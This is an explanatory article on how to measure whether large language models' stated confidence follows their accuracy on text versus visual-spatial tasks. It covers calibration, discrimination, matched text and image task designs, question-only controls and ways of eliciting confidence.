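# Uneven accuracy and uniform confidence in large language models: how to measure whether stated confidence follows accuracy across text and visual-spatial tasks

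## What uneven accuracy and uniform confidence mean

A biologist gives a large language model a written lab report and asks which sample had the highest yield. The model answers correctly. She then gives it a gel image from the same experiment and asks which band is darkest, and it answers incorrectly. When she asks how sure it is of each answer, it writes "95%" both times.

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to continue whatever text it receives. This lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Most leading models are now multimodal, meaning they accept images as well as text, and many papers call them vision-language models. Such a model can have uneven accuracy, doing very well on text tasks, which consist entirely of words or symbols, and badly on visual-spatial tasks, which depend on shape,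 position, movement or viewpoint. Its confidence is uniform if it reports about the same certainty on both.

Real data contain plenty of answers like the fictional biologist's second one. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten multimodal models on 161 questions about images life scientists work with, such as gels, plasmid maps and cell counts. The two best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, got 26.5% right. The researchers also asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "likely correct". No model was right more than 30% of the time on answers it rated 4 or 5.

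### How a model produces an answer and a confidence

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks one token, usually a likely one. For example, after "The capital of Australia is", "Canberra" might get a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.06. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

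Inside the model, each token is a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A picture has no tokens, so a multimodal model needs an extra component called a vision encoder. In the common design, the encoder cuts the image into small squares and turns them into vectors, and a further layer converts these into the format that the language model uses for words. The model then receives picture vectors and word vectors in one sequence and writes its answer token by token, as it does with text alone. It receives the words of a report intact, but only the encoder's summary of a gel image. If that summary loses the slight difference between two bands, the model can still write a fluent sentence about which is darker.

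A model can answer a question about an image wrongly because it perceives the image incorrectly or because it makes a reasoning error, and a single confidence score covers both. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to state separate confidence scores for its description of the image and for its reasoning from that description.

A language model generates its stated confidence the same way it generates its answer. *ConfTuner* (2025) explains that when a prompt asks for a line such as "Confidence: 80%", the model computes a probability for each candidate number and then writes one of them. Nothing in this process forces the number to match how often the model is right.

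The confidence rating a model states is not necessarily arbitrary. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internal computation outsiders can inspect, produces this rating. Information about confidence formed just after the answer's last token, stayed there, and later fed into the rating. This information included more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so the rating reflected some sort of evaluation of the answer, at least on the text questions they tested.

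On visual tasks, a model's stated confidence can depend only loosely on its answer. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the image description written by Qwen3-VL-4B, a small multimodal model, with a different one before the model rated its confidence. The rating hardly changed in about 40% of comparisons. When they replaced the final answer instead, the rating hardly changed in 58–72% of comparisons. In one example, the model interrupted its reasoning six times to express doubt, reached a wrong answer and rated its confidence 9 out of 10. Results from a 4-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about the largest models, but the example shows that a model can express doubt in its text and still report high confidence.

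### The terms

*Stated confidence* is the probability or rating a model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as the "95%" under the gel. *Internal confidence* is the certainty a researcher measures from the model's computation. If a model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question after assigning the token "B" a probability of 0.6, its internal confidence is 60%, whatever confidence it then states.

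A model's stated confidence can differ from its internal confidence, so evidence about one is poor evidence about the other. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two question by question in 30 models on text tasks and found an average correlation of 0.135, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes uninformative stated confidence alongside an internal signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. Internal signals can also track accuracy on images. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, gave multimodal models simple visual choices, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. The models were right more often when their scores for the two options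 were further apart, even among pictures of equal difficulty. Most users never see these scores and usually have only the model's stated confidence.

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 of them are right.

*Overconfidence* is mean confidence minus accuracy on the same questions, so a negative value means underconfidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of text questions and found mean confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%, an overconfidence of 9 points.

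*Discrimination* is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of how high that confidence is on average. A model discriminates well if it states 90% confidence in most of its right answers and 60% in most of its wrong ones. If it states 75% for every answer, it does not discriminate at all, because its right and wrong answers get the same confidence.

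### Good calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

A model that answers 75 out of 100 questions correctly and states 75% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 25 errors. Suppose another model answers half its questions correctly, and states 95% confidence for each right answer and 90% for each wrong one. Its discrimination is perfect, because anyone who knew the pattern could pick out every error. But it is badly calibrated, because it is always right when it states 95% and never right when it states 90%.

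*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) had ChatGPT-3.5 predict the winners of American football games for nine weeks. The model estimated that 67.1% of its predictions would be right, and 66.4% were. But a randomly chosen correct prediction had only a 55% chance of having higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With 134 predictions, that is statistically indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance.

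*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested whether six models could match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, showed much the same pattern here: it was right 63% of the time at a mean confidence of 64%, but its confidence had almost no correlation with whether it was right. Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, was right 94% of the time at 67% confidence, and DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time at 88%. The study used only three texts, so it can't show how common these results are. It does show that a model's average confidence can match its accuracy even when its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right.

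Cash and colleagues found the reverse when they had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash guess what hand-drawn sketches depicted, in sets of 20. On average, it got fewer than one right per set and estimated afterwards that it had got 14.4 right. Yet a randomly chosen correct guess had a 74% chance of having higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, although this figure is uncertain because only about 28 of 600 guesses were correct. Gemini's numbers were therefore badly misleading if taken literally, but ranking the guesses by confidence would have tended to put the correct ones near the top.

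Lowering a model's stated confidence can correct overconfidence if the model is still more confident in the answers that are more likely to be correct. If its confidence is unrelated to accuracy, lowering it doesn't make the wrong answers any easier to identify.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The complaint about the biologist's model contains three claims: accuracy differs between text and visual-spatial tasks, confidence does not, and users are worse off as a result. People tend to make these claims together, but any of them can be true without the others.

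A low score on picture questions does not establish that a model is less accurate on pictures than on text, because the questions may simply be hard. Lau and colleagues had no text version of their questions, so a model that failed might have lacked the biology rather than misread the images. Two of their results suggest that misreading was the problem. First, between 83% and 93% of each model's errors fell into categories such as miscounting or picking the wrong value, though these shares are rough because another language model sorted the errors without seeing the images. Second, when Claude Opus 5 could use code to crop, zoom and measure the pictures, its accuracy rose from 24.4% to 65.8%, a gain it could hardly have made without knowing much of the biology. This result also shows that accuracy depends on the tools a model has, so a gap between text and pictures measured without tools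 may shrink a good deal once the model has them.

Some comparisons show no gap in accuracy between text and visual tasks. In experiments by Cash and colleagues, ChatGPT correctly named about 63% of the sketches and correctly answered about 63% of a set of text trivia questions. These scores don't establish equal skill, because the trivia questions had two options each, so guessing alone would earn 50%, while the sketches had no options. The researchers also used different versions of ChatGPT for the two tasks.

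The claim that confidence is uniform is the most contested. Whether Gemini 1.5 Flash appears to support it depends on when the model is asked for its confidence. The model got about 5% of the sketches and 45% of the trivia right. Afterwards, it estimated its scores at 72% and 75%, a difference of 3 points when accuracy differed by about 40. Before each round, it had predicted 50% for the sketches and 67% for the trivia, a 17-point difference that makes its confidence look fairly responsive to the task.

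Other results count against the claim more directly, at least for text. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess how old a person would be at death and to give the probability that the guess fell within a set number of years. With a margin of one year, the true probability averaged 9.6% and the stated one 34.2%; with a margin of twenty years, the figures were 92.0% and 80.5%. Stated confidence therefore rose a little over half as much as accuracy. The correlation between confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and 0.48 for the other six. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that Claude models were underconfident when they had to name the writer of a text. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was overconfident, with 43% confidence and 5% accuracy, but 43% is still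 well short of certainty.

Much of the disagreement arises because "does not differ" is ambiguous. It can mean that confidence is the same on both kinds of task, which is untrue of many models, or that confidence differs much less than accuracy does. The second claim has better support so far, and a mismatch of that kind is enough to cause most of the harm. But the age-at-death and authorship tests used only text, and a model that lowers its confidence on a hard text question may or may not do so on a hard picture, so this has to be measured for each model.

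Testing models alone cannot establish whether their stated confidence misleads users. Cash and colleagues cite two findings that make it plausible. Steyvers and colleagues found that people's confidence in language models' answers exceeds the models' internal confidence, and Colombatto and Fleming found that people attribute more confidence to an AI system than to a person who gives the same response. Both findings concern trust in general. A direct test would show people answers from text and visual-spatial tasks, along with the model's stated confidence, and record which answers they accept and which they check. Users who already distrust a model's reading of charts may ignore its stated confidence and come to no harm.

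### Why the user bears the cost

Suppose a model answers 100 text questions and 100 picture questions. It gets 95 of the text questions and 55 of the picture questions right, but states 95% confidence in all 200 answers. That figure is accurate for the text questions and 40 points too high for the picture questions. The model has made 50 errors, 45 of them on picture questions, and the user has time to check 40 answers. Because the stated confidence is the same for every answer, it can't help her choose which ones to check, and a random 40 would contain about 10 errors. If the model had stated 55% confidence in the picture answers, she would have checked 40 of those and found about 18 errors.

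She can see which questions came with a picture, but not how much worse the model does on them, and the stated confidence was the only part of its answer that could have shown her this. The problem is harder when a single document mixes text and charts, because she cannot tell whether a sentence in the model's summary came from a paragraph or from a misread axis. Michael and colleagues write that people who do not know when to look for a second source must either watch over the model constantly or stop using it for the work.

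Lowering the model's confidence equally on every answer would not help her either. If it wrote "75%" beside all 200 answers, 150 of which were right, its calibration over the whole set would be perfect and its overconfidence zero, but she still would not know which 40 to check.

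## Choosing text and visual-spatial tasks that can be compared

The example of the 200 answers assumed that the model was 95% accurate on text questions and 55% accurate on picture questions. Anyone testing a real model has to measure both figures. The quick way is to run the model on a well-known set of text questions and a well-known set of image questions, then subtract one score from the other. Suppose the model gets 95% on the first set and 40% on the second while stating about 90% confidence throughout. Those results alone don't establish that it is generally accurate on text tasks and inaccurate on visual ones, or that its confidence generally fails to reflect the difference.

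That may be true of the model, but the subtraction doesn't establish it, because the two sets differ in much more than the presence of a picture.

### What an easy text test beside a hard image test confuses

A task's input format (words or pixels) is separate from its spatial content, though the two are easily confused. A photograph of a page of prose is an image with almost no spatial content, and a chess position in written notation is text with spatial content.

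The image questions may also be harder than the text questions or require more specialist knowledge, as with *VIALS*, which has no text version. The difference in difficulty is likely to be large if the text questions come from a school exam and the image questions come from a benchmark that became famous because models failed it.

Then there is the chance level, the score a model would get by guessing. A score of 60% is poor on questions with two options, decent on questions with four, and better still on questions with no options at all. A simple correction puts them on one scale:

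corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Corrected for guessing, 60% accuracy becomes 20% with two options and 47% with four. The formula assumes that a model which doesn't know the answer picks evenly among the options. This is only roughly true, so it is safer to use the same answer format for both kinds of task. Format alone can change accuracy considerably. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave models text-based pattern puzzles, once with eight options and once with a blank to fill in. GPT-5 rose from 54.0% to 60.5% when it had to fill in the answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56.0% to 38.5%.

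This affects the confidence question as much as the accuracy question. If the image questions are simply harder, a model that states 90% confidence on both sets is not adjusting its confidence for difficulty, and it will probably be overconfident on hard text questions too. Someone who attributes the overconfidence to images will correct the model's confidence only on image questions, leaving it overconfident on difficult text such as a hard contract or proof.

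### A two-by-two design

The remedy for the first confusion is to vary input format and spatial content separately. This gives four kinds of task:

| | Text input | Image input |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-spatial content** | A question about a written passage | The same question about a photograph of the passage |
| **Spatial content** | A question about a floor plan described in words | The same question about a drawing of the plan |

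Each row contains matched tasks, which have the same content and answers but are given once as text and once as an image. Suppose a model gets 95% on the written passage, 93% on the photographed passage, 85% on the described floor plan and 50% on the drawn one. The faulty design would include only the written passage and the drawn floor plan, giving a gap of 45 points. The full table shows that switching to an image lowers accuracy by 2 points when the content isn't spatial, and switching to spatial content lowers it by 10 points when the input is text. If the drawn floor plan combined only these two effects, the model would get 83% on it. It gets 50%, so the remaining 33 points come from the combination, which statisticians call an interaction. The model can handle images and spatial content separately, but it has trouble getting spatial information out of an image.

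A different model could have the same 45-point gap with accuracies of 95%, 93%, 52% and 50%. That model has trouble with spatial content in both text and images, so a better vision encoder would do little to improve its accuracy.

The tester should then record stated confidence in all four cells. A model might lower its confidence by the right amount, 10 points, for the described floor plan but not at all for the drawn one. Comparing only two opposite corners of the table would hide that its confidence responds to difficulty in only one format.

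Matching also lets us compare answers question by question. Out of 100 floor-plan questions, a model might get 55 right in both forms, 30 right only as text, 5 right only as an image and 10 wrong in both. The accuracy gap is 25 points, give or take about 10 for sampling error. The 30 questions it got right only as text are worth reading one by one because, barring luck, the model has the knowledge and reasoning they require but didn't get the information it needed from the picture.

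### Spatial problems posed in words

*Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) found that language models do not necessarily do badly on spatial content in text form. Testers leave this cell empty more often than any other, perhaps because they take poor performance for granted. The paper used a task that psychologists designed in 1989 to study mental imagery in people. The subject reads instructions to, for example, imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom centre, then names the resulting object, in this case an umbrella. McCarty and Morales gave 60 such problems to 100 people and a range of models. They included 48 new problems so that no model could have seen those in training.

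People averaged 2.85 out of 5. GPT-5 (3.35) and Gemini 3 Pro (3.65) scored clearly higher. McCarty and Morales also count OpenAI's o3 (3.13) as better than people, although the p-value of .0067 is above the .0028 threshold they set to account for multiple comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1 (2.65) did not differ significantly from people, and the open-weight models did much worse.

The models did this without seeing any images. When the researchers had o3 draw each step with an image generator and take the drawing into account, its average fell to 2.77. With more reasoning in words, GPT-5 improved from 2.04 at its lowest reasoning setting to 3.35 at its highest.

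These results rule out the simplest explanation for models' failures on visual-spatial tasks, that they can't handle shape and position at all. But they don't show that models handle every spatial problem well when it is described in words. The answers here are familiar, named objects, and McCarty and Morales allow that a model might reach "umbrella" by some verbal shortcut. Models would have less to guess from if the answer were a coordinate or an angle.

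In the same experiment, people responded with some form of "I don't know" 54 times, while the models never did, even on problems that almost nobody could solve.

### The same content as text and as an image

A direct test of input format keeps the question fixed and changes only how the model receives the content. *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2024) introduced SpatialEval, an early benchmark of this kind. Its three synthetic tasks use a grid of animals, a map of named shops, and a maze with a marked path. Each task comes as text, as an image, and as both together. The text versions list the animals row by row, give the shops' directions from one another, and draw the maze with keyboard characters. IsoBench, also from 2024, likewise gives models equivalent problems in different forms.

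The models are now old, but the pattern of results is still instructive:

| Accuracy | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4o, image | Claude 3 Opus, text | Claude 3 Opus, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal grid | 98.6% | 83.3% | 95.7% | 45.5% |
| Map | 61.6% | 61.7% | 61.9% | 34.8% |
| Maze | 35.3% | 41.0% | 27.7% | 16.3% |

On the map, the two models scored the same when given text but 27 points apart when given images. With images instead of text, GPT-4o scored 15 points lower on the grid, the same on the map, and slightly higher on the maze. So even for one model in 2024, the gap between text and image scores varied by task, and a tester who used only the map would have found no gap for GPT-4o.

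In the maze row, guessing would earn about 33%, because one of the three kinds of question was yes-or-no and the others had four options. GPT-4o's 35.3% on text is hardly better than that. When a model scores near chance in one form, a small difference between the forms is weak evidence about which is harder for it. The same is true when both scores are near 100%.

Matched versions of a task can also differ in how much work they take. Both versions of the map task contain enough information to answer, but someone looking at the picture can see at once how many shops lie south-west of the hot springs, while someone reading the text has to combine several statements, some of them about other pairs of shops. In the animal grid, the text version has the advantage because it already names each animal. A tester can guarantee only that both versions contain equal information, so it is worth having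 a few people try both to find out whether one is harder for them too.

### Images of text and images of shapes

In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) kept even the input format fixed by presenting two versions of each grid as image files. There were fifteen grids of 15 by 15 cells, with each cell either filled or empty. One version showed empty cells as full stops and filled cells as hash signs, while the other showed filled cells as black squares on white. Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking had to copy out the grids by looking, without running code.

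With the symbols, Claude copied 90.6% of cells correctly, ChatGPT 91.3% and Gemini 83.9%. With the squares, they got 66.9%, 65.9% and 73.3%. On average about 60 of the 225 cells were filled, so a model that reported every grid as empty would have got about 73% of cells right. With the squares, Claude and ChatGPT did worse than that and Gemini only equalled it.

A better measure here is F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of cells marked as filled that really were filled, and the share of filled cells that the model marked. F1 is low if either share is low, and a blank answer scores zero. Claude's F1 fell from 83.4% with symbols to 29.6% with squares, ChatGPT's from 84.0% to 39.2%, and Gemini's from 62.8% to 28.7%. Claude marked about 45 cells per grid as filled in the squares version, and marking 45 cells at random would have given an F1 of about 23%.

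Levental suggests that models behave as if they had one way of processing characters, which keeps track of where each one is, and a poorer way of processing everything else, which keeps only the rough layout. Levental acknowledges that this describes behaviour, and the experiment doesn't examine the internal workings of any model. It does address some rival explanations. Blurring from image compression should affect both versions, and both require an answer of the same length. Neighbouring black squares running together can't explain the problem either, at least for Claude, whose F1 was only 32.6% when Levental added gridlines.

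The experiment is small, with one run per condition through the companies' public websites. A second Gemini run gave worse results, and Levental reports the better one. Gemini also did fairly well with squares on the five emptiest grids, where its F1 averaged 68.0%, and much worse on fuller ones. But the drop for Claude and ChatGPT is too large for these weaknesses to explain.

Both versions of Levental's grids belong in the two-by-two table's cell for spatial content and image input, but accuracy differed by as much as 54 F1 points depending on whether the image contained characters. "Image input" is therefore too broad a label for a test set. Screenshots, forms and charts with printed values contain characters a model can read, while gels, X-rays and unlabelled diagrams mostly don't. If a tester mixes the two kinds, the average won't reflect accuracy on either.

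### When text helps, and what it helps with

Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on patients and gave them to ten models, in text and image versions. The test of spatial working memory is the most informative for this report. A token is hidden in one of several boxes, and the player opens boxes one at a time to find it. The token then moves to a box that hasn't held it before, and the search continues until every box has held it. The harder level has 12 boxes and two kinds of token. Models could see the full history of moves, so they didn't have to remember anything.

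The score multiplies the share of tokens found by the share of guesses that weren't avoidable errors, such as reopening a box already known to be empty. On the harder level with images alone, GPT-5 scored 0.631. It found every token in all three runs, but about 38 of its 99 guesses per run were avoidable errors, so the score doesn't mean 63% accuracy. GPT-5 scored 0.989 when a text description was added to the same images, and 1.000 with text alone.

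On the harder level, eleven participants who could also see the history did almost as well with images (an average of 0.957) as with text (0.970). The image version is therefore not a harder puzzle in itself, which model scores alone could not show.

GPT-5's perfect score on text alone shows that it could manipulate the information without error once it had it in words. Its difficulty with the images therefore more likely lay in extracting the state of the boxes from the picture, although Haznitrama and colleagues interpret its improvement as a sign that models struggle to manipulate information they already have. GPT-5 may have reached 0.989 with text and image together by reading the text and ignoring the image, so the jump doesn't show that text helped it interpret the picture. Some older models certainly tended to rely on the text. When Wang and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.6-34B both a text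 description and a picture of the animal grid, it got 39.0% right, compared with 59.1% from the text alone. Combining text and image can show users how to get better answers, but it can't measure how well a model extracts information from images.

Adding text didn't help every model either. On the easier level, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 0.630 with images alone to 0.256 with images and text. The drop could be due to chance, since each condition had only three runs and results varied widely between them, but it is a reason not to assume that a text description will always help.

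Two details complicate the comparison between text alone and images alone. First, the player answers with a box number in the text version, but in the image versions human participants, at least, answer with a column and a row, counted from zero. In many of their errors on images, the weaker models named a box that didn't exist. Grok 4.1 Fast did this in about 51 of its 64 guesses on the easier level and never in text. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from having to write coordinates. Second, numbering the boxes removes most of the need for spatial reasoning, since a player can solve the text version by crossing numbers off a list. The comparison between images alone and images with text is cleaner because the answer format stays the same.

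The two versions of the second test, Raven's matrices, aren't matched at all, but a human baseline still helps in comparing them. In the image version, the player sees a three-by-three arrangement of figures with one missing and picks the figure that completes the pattern. The text version uses new problems that the researchers wrote with strings of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-5 got 54% of the text problems right and about 28% of the image problems, which alone could mean that the image problems were harder. But people did better on the image problems. Nine participants averaged 43% on the text problems, while an earlier study put people's average on the image problems at 81%. The samples are small and different people did the two versions, so the size of that difference is uncertain. Still, GPT-5's lower score on the image problems doesn't come from a difficulty that people share.

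### Questions that can be answered without the image

Even a well-matched image question may not test vision. If a question asks what colour the fire engine in a photograph is, "red" will usually be right. Answer options can give the answer away, a question's wording can presuppose it, and the whole question may have appeared in the model's training data. To check for these problems, researchers can use a question-only control, in which they run the same questions without the image and count how many the model still answers correctly.

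On many image benchmarks, models can get a large share of their score without the images. In the 2026 Stanford study *Mirage*, models kept 70–80% of their image-benchmark scores when given no image. A model that scores 80% with images would therefore score 56–64% without them, so only 16–24 points would depend on the images. Someone comparing that 80% with a text score of 85% would think the model handled images almost as well as text, even though most of the 80% could be earned from text alone.

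An image test that can be answered without its images makes the gap between text and images look too small, whereas the hard image test at the start of this section made it look too big. Such a test also distorts the comparison of confidence. If a model states 85% confidence on its questions and gets 80% right, the model looks well calibrated on visual tasks, even though it is mostly confident about its general knowledge.

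A low question-only score is reassuring but needs the same scrutiny. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran this control on their benchmark, ActiveVision, and GPT-5.5 got 2 of 85 questions right without the images. That suggests the questions reveal little about the answers, but GPT-5.5 was using its lowest reasoning setting, where it also got only 2 of 85 (2.4%) right with the images. At its highest setting it reached 10.6% with images, and a fair comparison for that figure would need a question-only run at the same setting.

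The useful number is the difference between the runs with and without the image, with everything else held fixed. Testers who also want to delete questions that a model can answer without the image can repeat that run several times and delete only the questions it consistently gets right. With four options, a model that knows nothing will get about a quarter of the questions right by luck, so deleting questions after a single run would remove many good ones. Some models will decline to answer because the image is missing. The tester should count these refusals separately from wrong answers, since declining is the desired response.

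Asking for confidence during the control, when the model answers without the picture, takes almost no extra work. If the model states as much confidence without the picture as with it, its confidence isn't based on the picture.

### How large the gap is now

Recent benchmarks give very different answers, largely because they ask for different things.

ActiveVision has five questions for each of 17 tasks, which include counting closed loops in a tangle of ropes, following a line of arrows to its end, and finding which shapes differ between two panels. Zhang and colleagues tested six leading models at their highest reasoning settings. GPT-5.5 did best, answering 10.6% of questions correctly. Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%, and three people averaged 96.1%. With only 85 questions, GPT-5.5's true rate could be from about 6% to 19%, so the ranking of the models is unreliable, but sampling error is too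 small to explain the gap between the models and people.

Tools change the result considerably, as they did for the lab images in *VIALS*. Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the questions when it could write and run code to process the pictures, but it took about 14 minutes per question, compared with about half a minute for people. The models with tools also failed to notice when their code had misread an image, even when checking the marked-up picture the code produced would have revealed the mistake.

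*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents 125 kinds of puzzle that the player solves by clicking and dragging in a web browser, such as moving a sofa around the corner of a corridor. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3%, and people 94.1%. GPT-6 Astra came closest to people on puzzles that involve mentally rotating or folding an object (85.3% against 92.0%) and was furthest behind on puzzles that require following objects over time (52.0% against 94.7%). Ding and colleagues attribute most of the strongest models' failures to misreading the screen.

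The 10.6% and the 74.1% come from different models on different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure a few months of progress. Claude Fable 5 got 3.5% on ActiveVision, and its close successor, Fable 5.1, got 44.5% on TuringSpace, which suggests that scores depend heavily on the choice of test. In TuringSpace a model sees a new screenshot after each move and can correct itself, while in the main ActiveVision test it gets one image and gives one answer.

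Neither benchmark has a matched text version, so they measure the gap between models and people on visual tasks rather than the gap between text and images. The human scores show that the tasks aren't hard for everyone, and the tasks need no specialist knowledge, which rules out two of the five confusions. But the benchmarks can't separate trouble with images from trouble with spatial reasoning, and TuringSpace also requires planning and accurate clicking. ActiveVision has no text version because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pictures that no short description could capture. However, since a program generates the underlying shapes, a tester could turn a few of the tasks into text, for example by listing which dots a line connects and asking for the number of separate groups.

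Exam questions give a figure closer to ordinary use. A 2026 study of radiology questions found 95% accuracy on text and 65% on images. Such a comparison is matched only if the same questions appear in both forms, which is seldom true of exams. A question with an X-ray usually tests whether the candidate can read it, a skill that text-only questions don't test. The 30-point gap is therefore a fair description of what a user of that exam material would experience, but a poor estimate of how much the images themselves reduce accuracy.

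The matched experiments are better evidence about the effect of images, but they don't yield a single number either. GPT-5's score fell by 0.37 on the harder box-search task when images replaced text, and Claude Opus 4.6's F1 fell by 54 points when squares replaced characters. Both figures come from artificial tasks with few trials, and newer models have appeared since. The results support the claim that a model can fail on an image even when it can solve the same problem in another form. They don't measure how often this happens with the charts and photographs that people upload.

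On that question, benchmarks designed to expose a weakness will overstate the gap. Zhang and colleagues designed ActiveVision to be difficult for anyone who looks only once, and Ding and colleagues accepted a puzzle only after two people had confirmed that it was easy. Choosing tasks because people find them easy, or because models are likely to find them hard, guarantees some of the gap. Everyday images often contain text, which models read well. Zhang and colleagues report that leading models score close to the maximum on two popular image benchmarks, one of them about charts, but such scores need a question-only control before they count as evidence of good vision. Ordinary work isn't always easy for models either, as the low scores on *VIALS* showed. Users need to know the gap on their own material, which no published benchmark can measure.

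### A short checklist

For someone designing a comparison, or judging another person's:

- Use the same questions, answers and answer format in text and image form. If that is impossible, describe the result as a difference between two tests and don't attribute it to the images.
- Include non-spatial images and spatial problems in words, so that all four cells of the table have data.
- Separate images that contain readable text from images that don't.
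- Have a few people who know the subject try both forms, to check that one isn't simply harder.
- Work out what a lazy strategy would score, such as guessing, always giving the most common answer or leaving everything blank.
- Run the question-only control at the same reasoning setting, and ask for confidence there too.
- Decide beforehand whether the model may use code to crop, enlarge or measure images, and report the score with and without it if users will have the choice.
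- Find out how the questions were selected. If someone kept them because models fail them, the gap won't carry over to everyday use.

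## Asking a model how confident it is

Once a tester has comparable text and image questions, she needs a confidence figure for each answer, which she usually gets by asking the model. How she asks affects the figure, sometimes by more than the difference between text and images that she is trying to measure.

### Numbers, short scales and probabilities for every option

Most testers ask the model for a number from 0 to 100, because they can compare a percentage directly with accuracy. But models use few of the 101 values. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that on arithmetic problems, the models of that time mostly stated multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and were right much less often than those percentages implied.

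Newer models still give the same few confidence values most of the time. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on three sets of text questions. Each model's three most common confidence values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right.

Dai and Wang also tried other scales, adding a seventh model. For all seven, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, and a scale from 0 to 5 did worst. The gains were modest. On a ratio where 1 means that confidence captures all the available information about which answers are right, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. The 0 to 20 scale probably loses little detail, because each step equals five points on the 0 to 100 scale, where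 about nine in ten replies were already multiples of five. Starting the scale at 60 was meant to make models spread their answers out, but replies bunched even closer to the top, and GPT-5.2's ratio fell to 0.69.

A scale can also consist of words. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) had models choose between "I am very sure", "I am sure" and "I am not sure". Users can easily understand such phrases, and a tester can use them to rank answers, but she can't calculate overconfidence without deciding what percentage each phrase stands for. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) spaced seven phrases evenly between 0 and 1, so "high" counts as 83%. That is a reasonable convention, but if a model is right 70% of the time when it writes "high", the 13-point gap may be at least partly due to the convention rather than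 to overconfidence.

For multiple-choice questions, a tester can ask the model for a probability for every option, as Michael and colleagues did. This shows how close the model's second choice was to its first. The tester can also check whether the probabilities add up to 100%. When they didn't, Michael and colleagues divided each one by the total. For example, 60%, 30%, 20% and 10% add up to 120%, so they would become 50%, 25%, 17% and 8%.

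Asking for all the probabilities in one reply is better. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of four options separately, the probabilities added up to between about 135% and 315% on average, depending on the method. If the total is 300%, rescaling the probabilities to sum to 100% would turn a stated 90% into 30%. Anyone who rescales them should therefore keep the original figures and report the totals.

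If a question has no answer options, the tester can ask the model for several best guesses with a probability for each. Xiong and colleagues compared this prompt with four others, and none of their methods was consistently the best.

### One question at a time or the total score

A confidence figure for every answer lets the tester measure both overconfidence and discrimination. An estimate of the total score is easier to collect, but it lets the tester measure only overconfidence. If a model estimates that it got 14 out of 20 right, the tester can't tell which six answers it counted as wrong.

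*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) uses a separate prompt to ask the model how many of a set of questions it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10, on the idea that answering a question may interfere with judging confidence. Testers who use this method should keep text and image questions in separate sets, because a single estimate for a mixed set could hide a difference between the two.

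In their football study, Cash and colleagues asked for both kinds of estimate. The confidence scale for each game ran from 50% to 100%, which suits a choice between two teams. The equivalent scale for questions with four options would start at 25%. Starting the scale at the chance level could therefore lead to different scales for text and images, so a scale from 0% to 100% is safer.

### Before or after the answer, and in which conversation

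A model can estimate how well it will do before it attempts a task, or how well it did afterwards, when it can take its answer into account. The two estimates can differ greatly, as they did when Gemini 1.5 Flash guessed the sketches. People need the earlier estimate to decide whether to give a model a chart at all, and the later one to decide whether to check its answer.

When a single reply includes both an answer and a confidence figure, it is better to ask for the confidence second. A figure given before the answer can't reflect the finished answer unless the model has already reached that answer in its reasoning.

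The tester can also paste the question and answer into a new conversation and ask for the model's confidence there. In a related test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. On general-knowledge questions, six open-weight models gave percentages that averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared as their own. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 11 points with percentages and 22 with the seven phrases.

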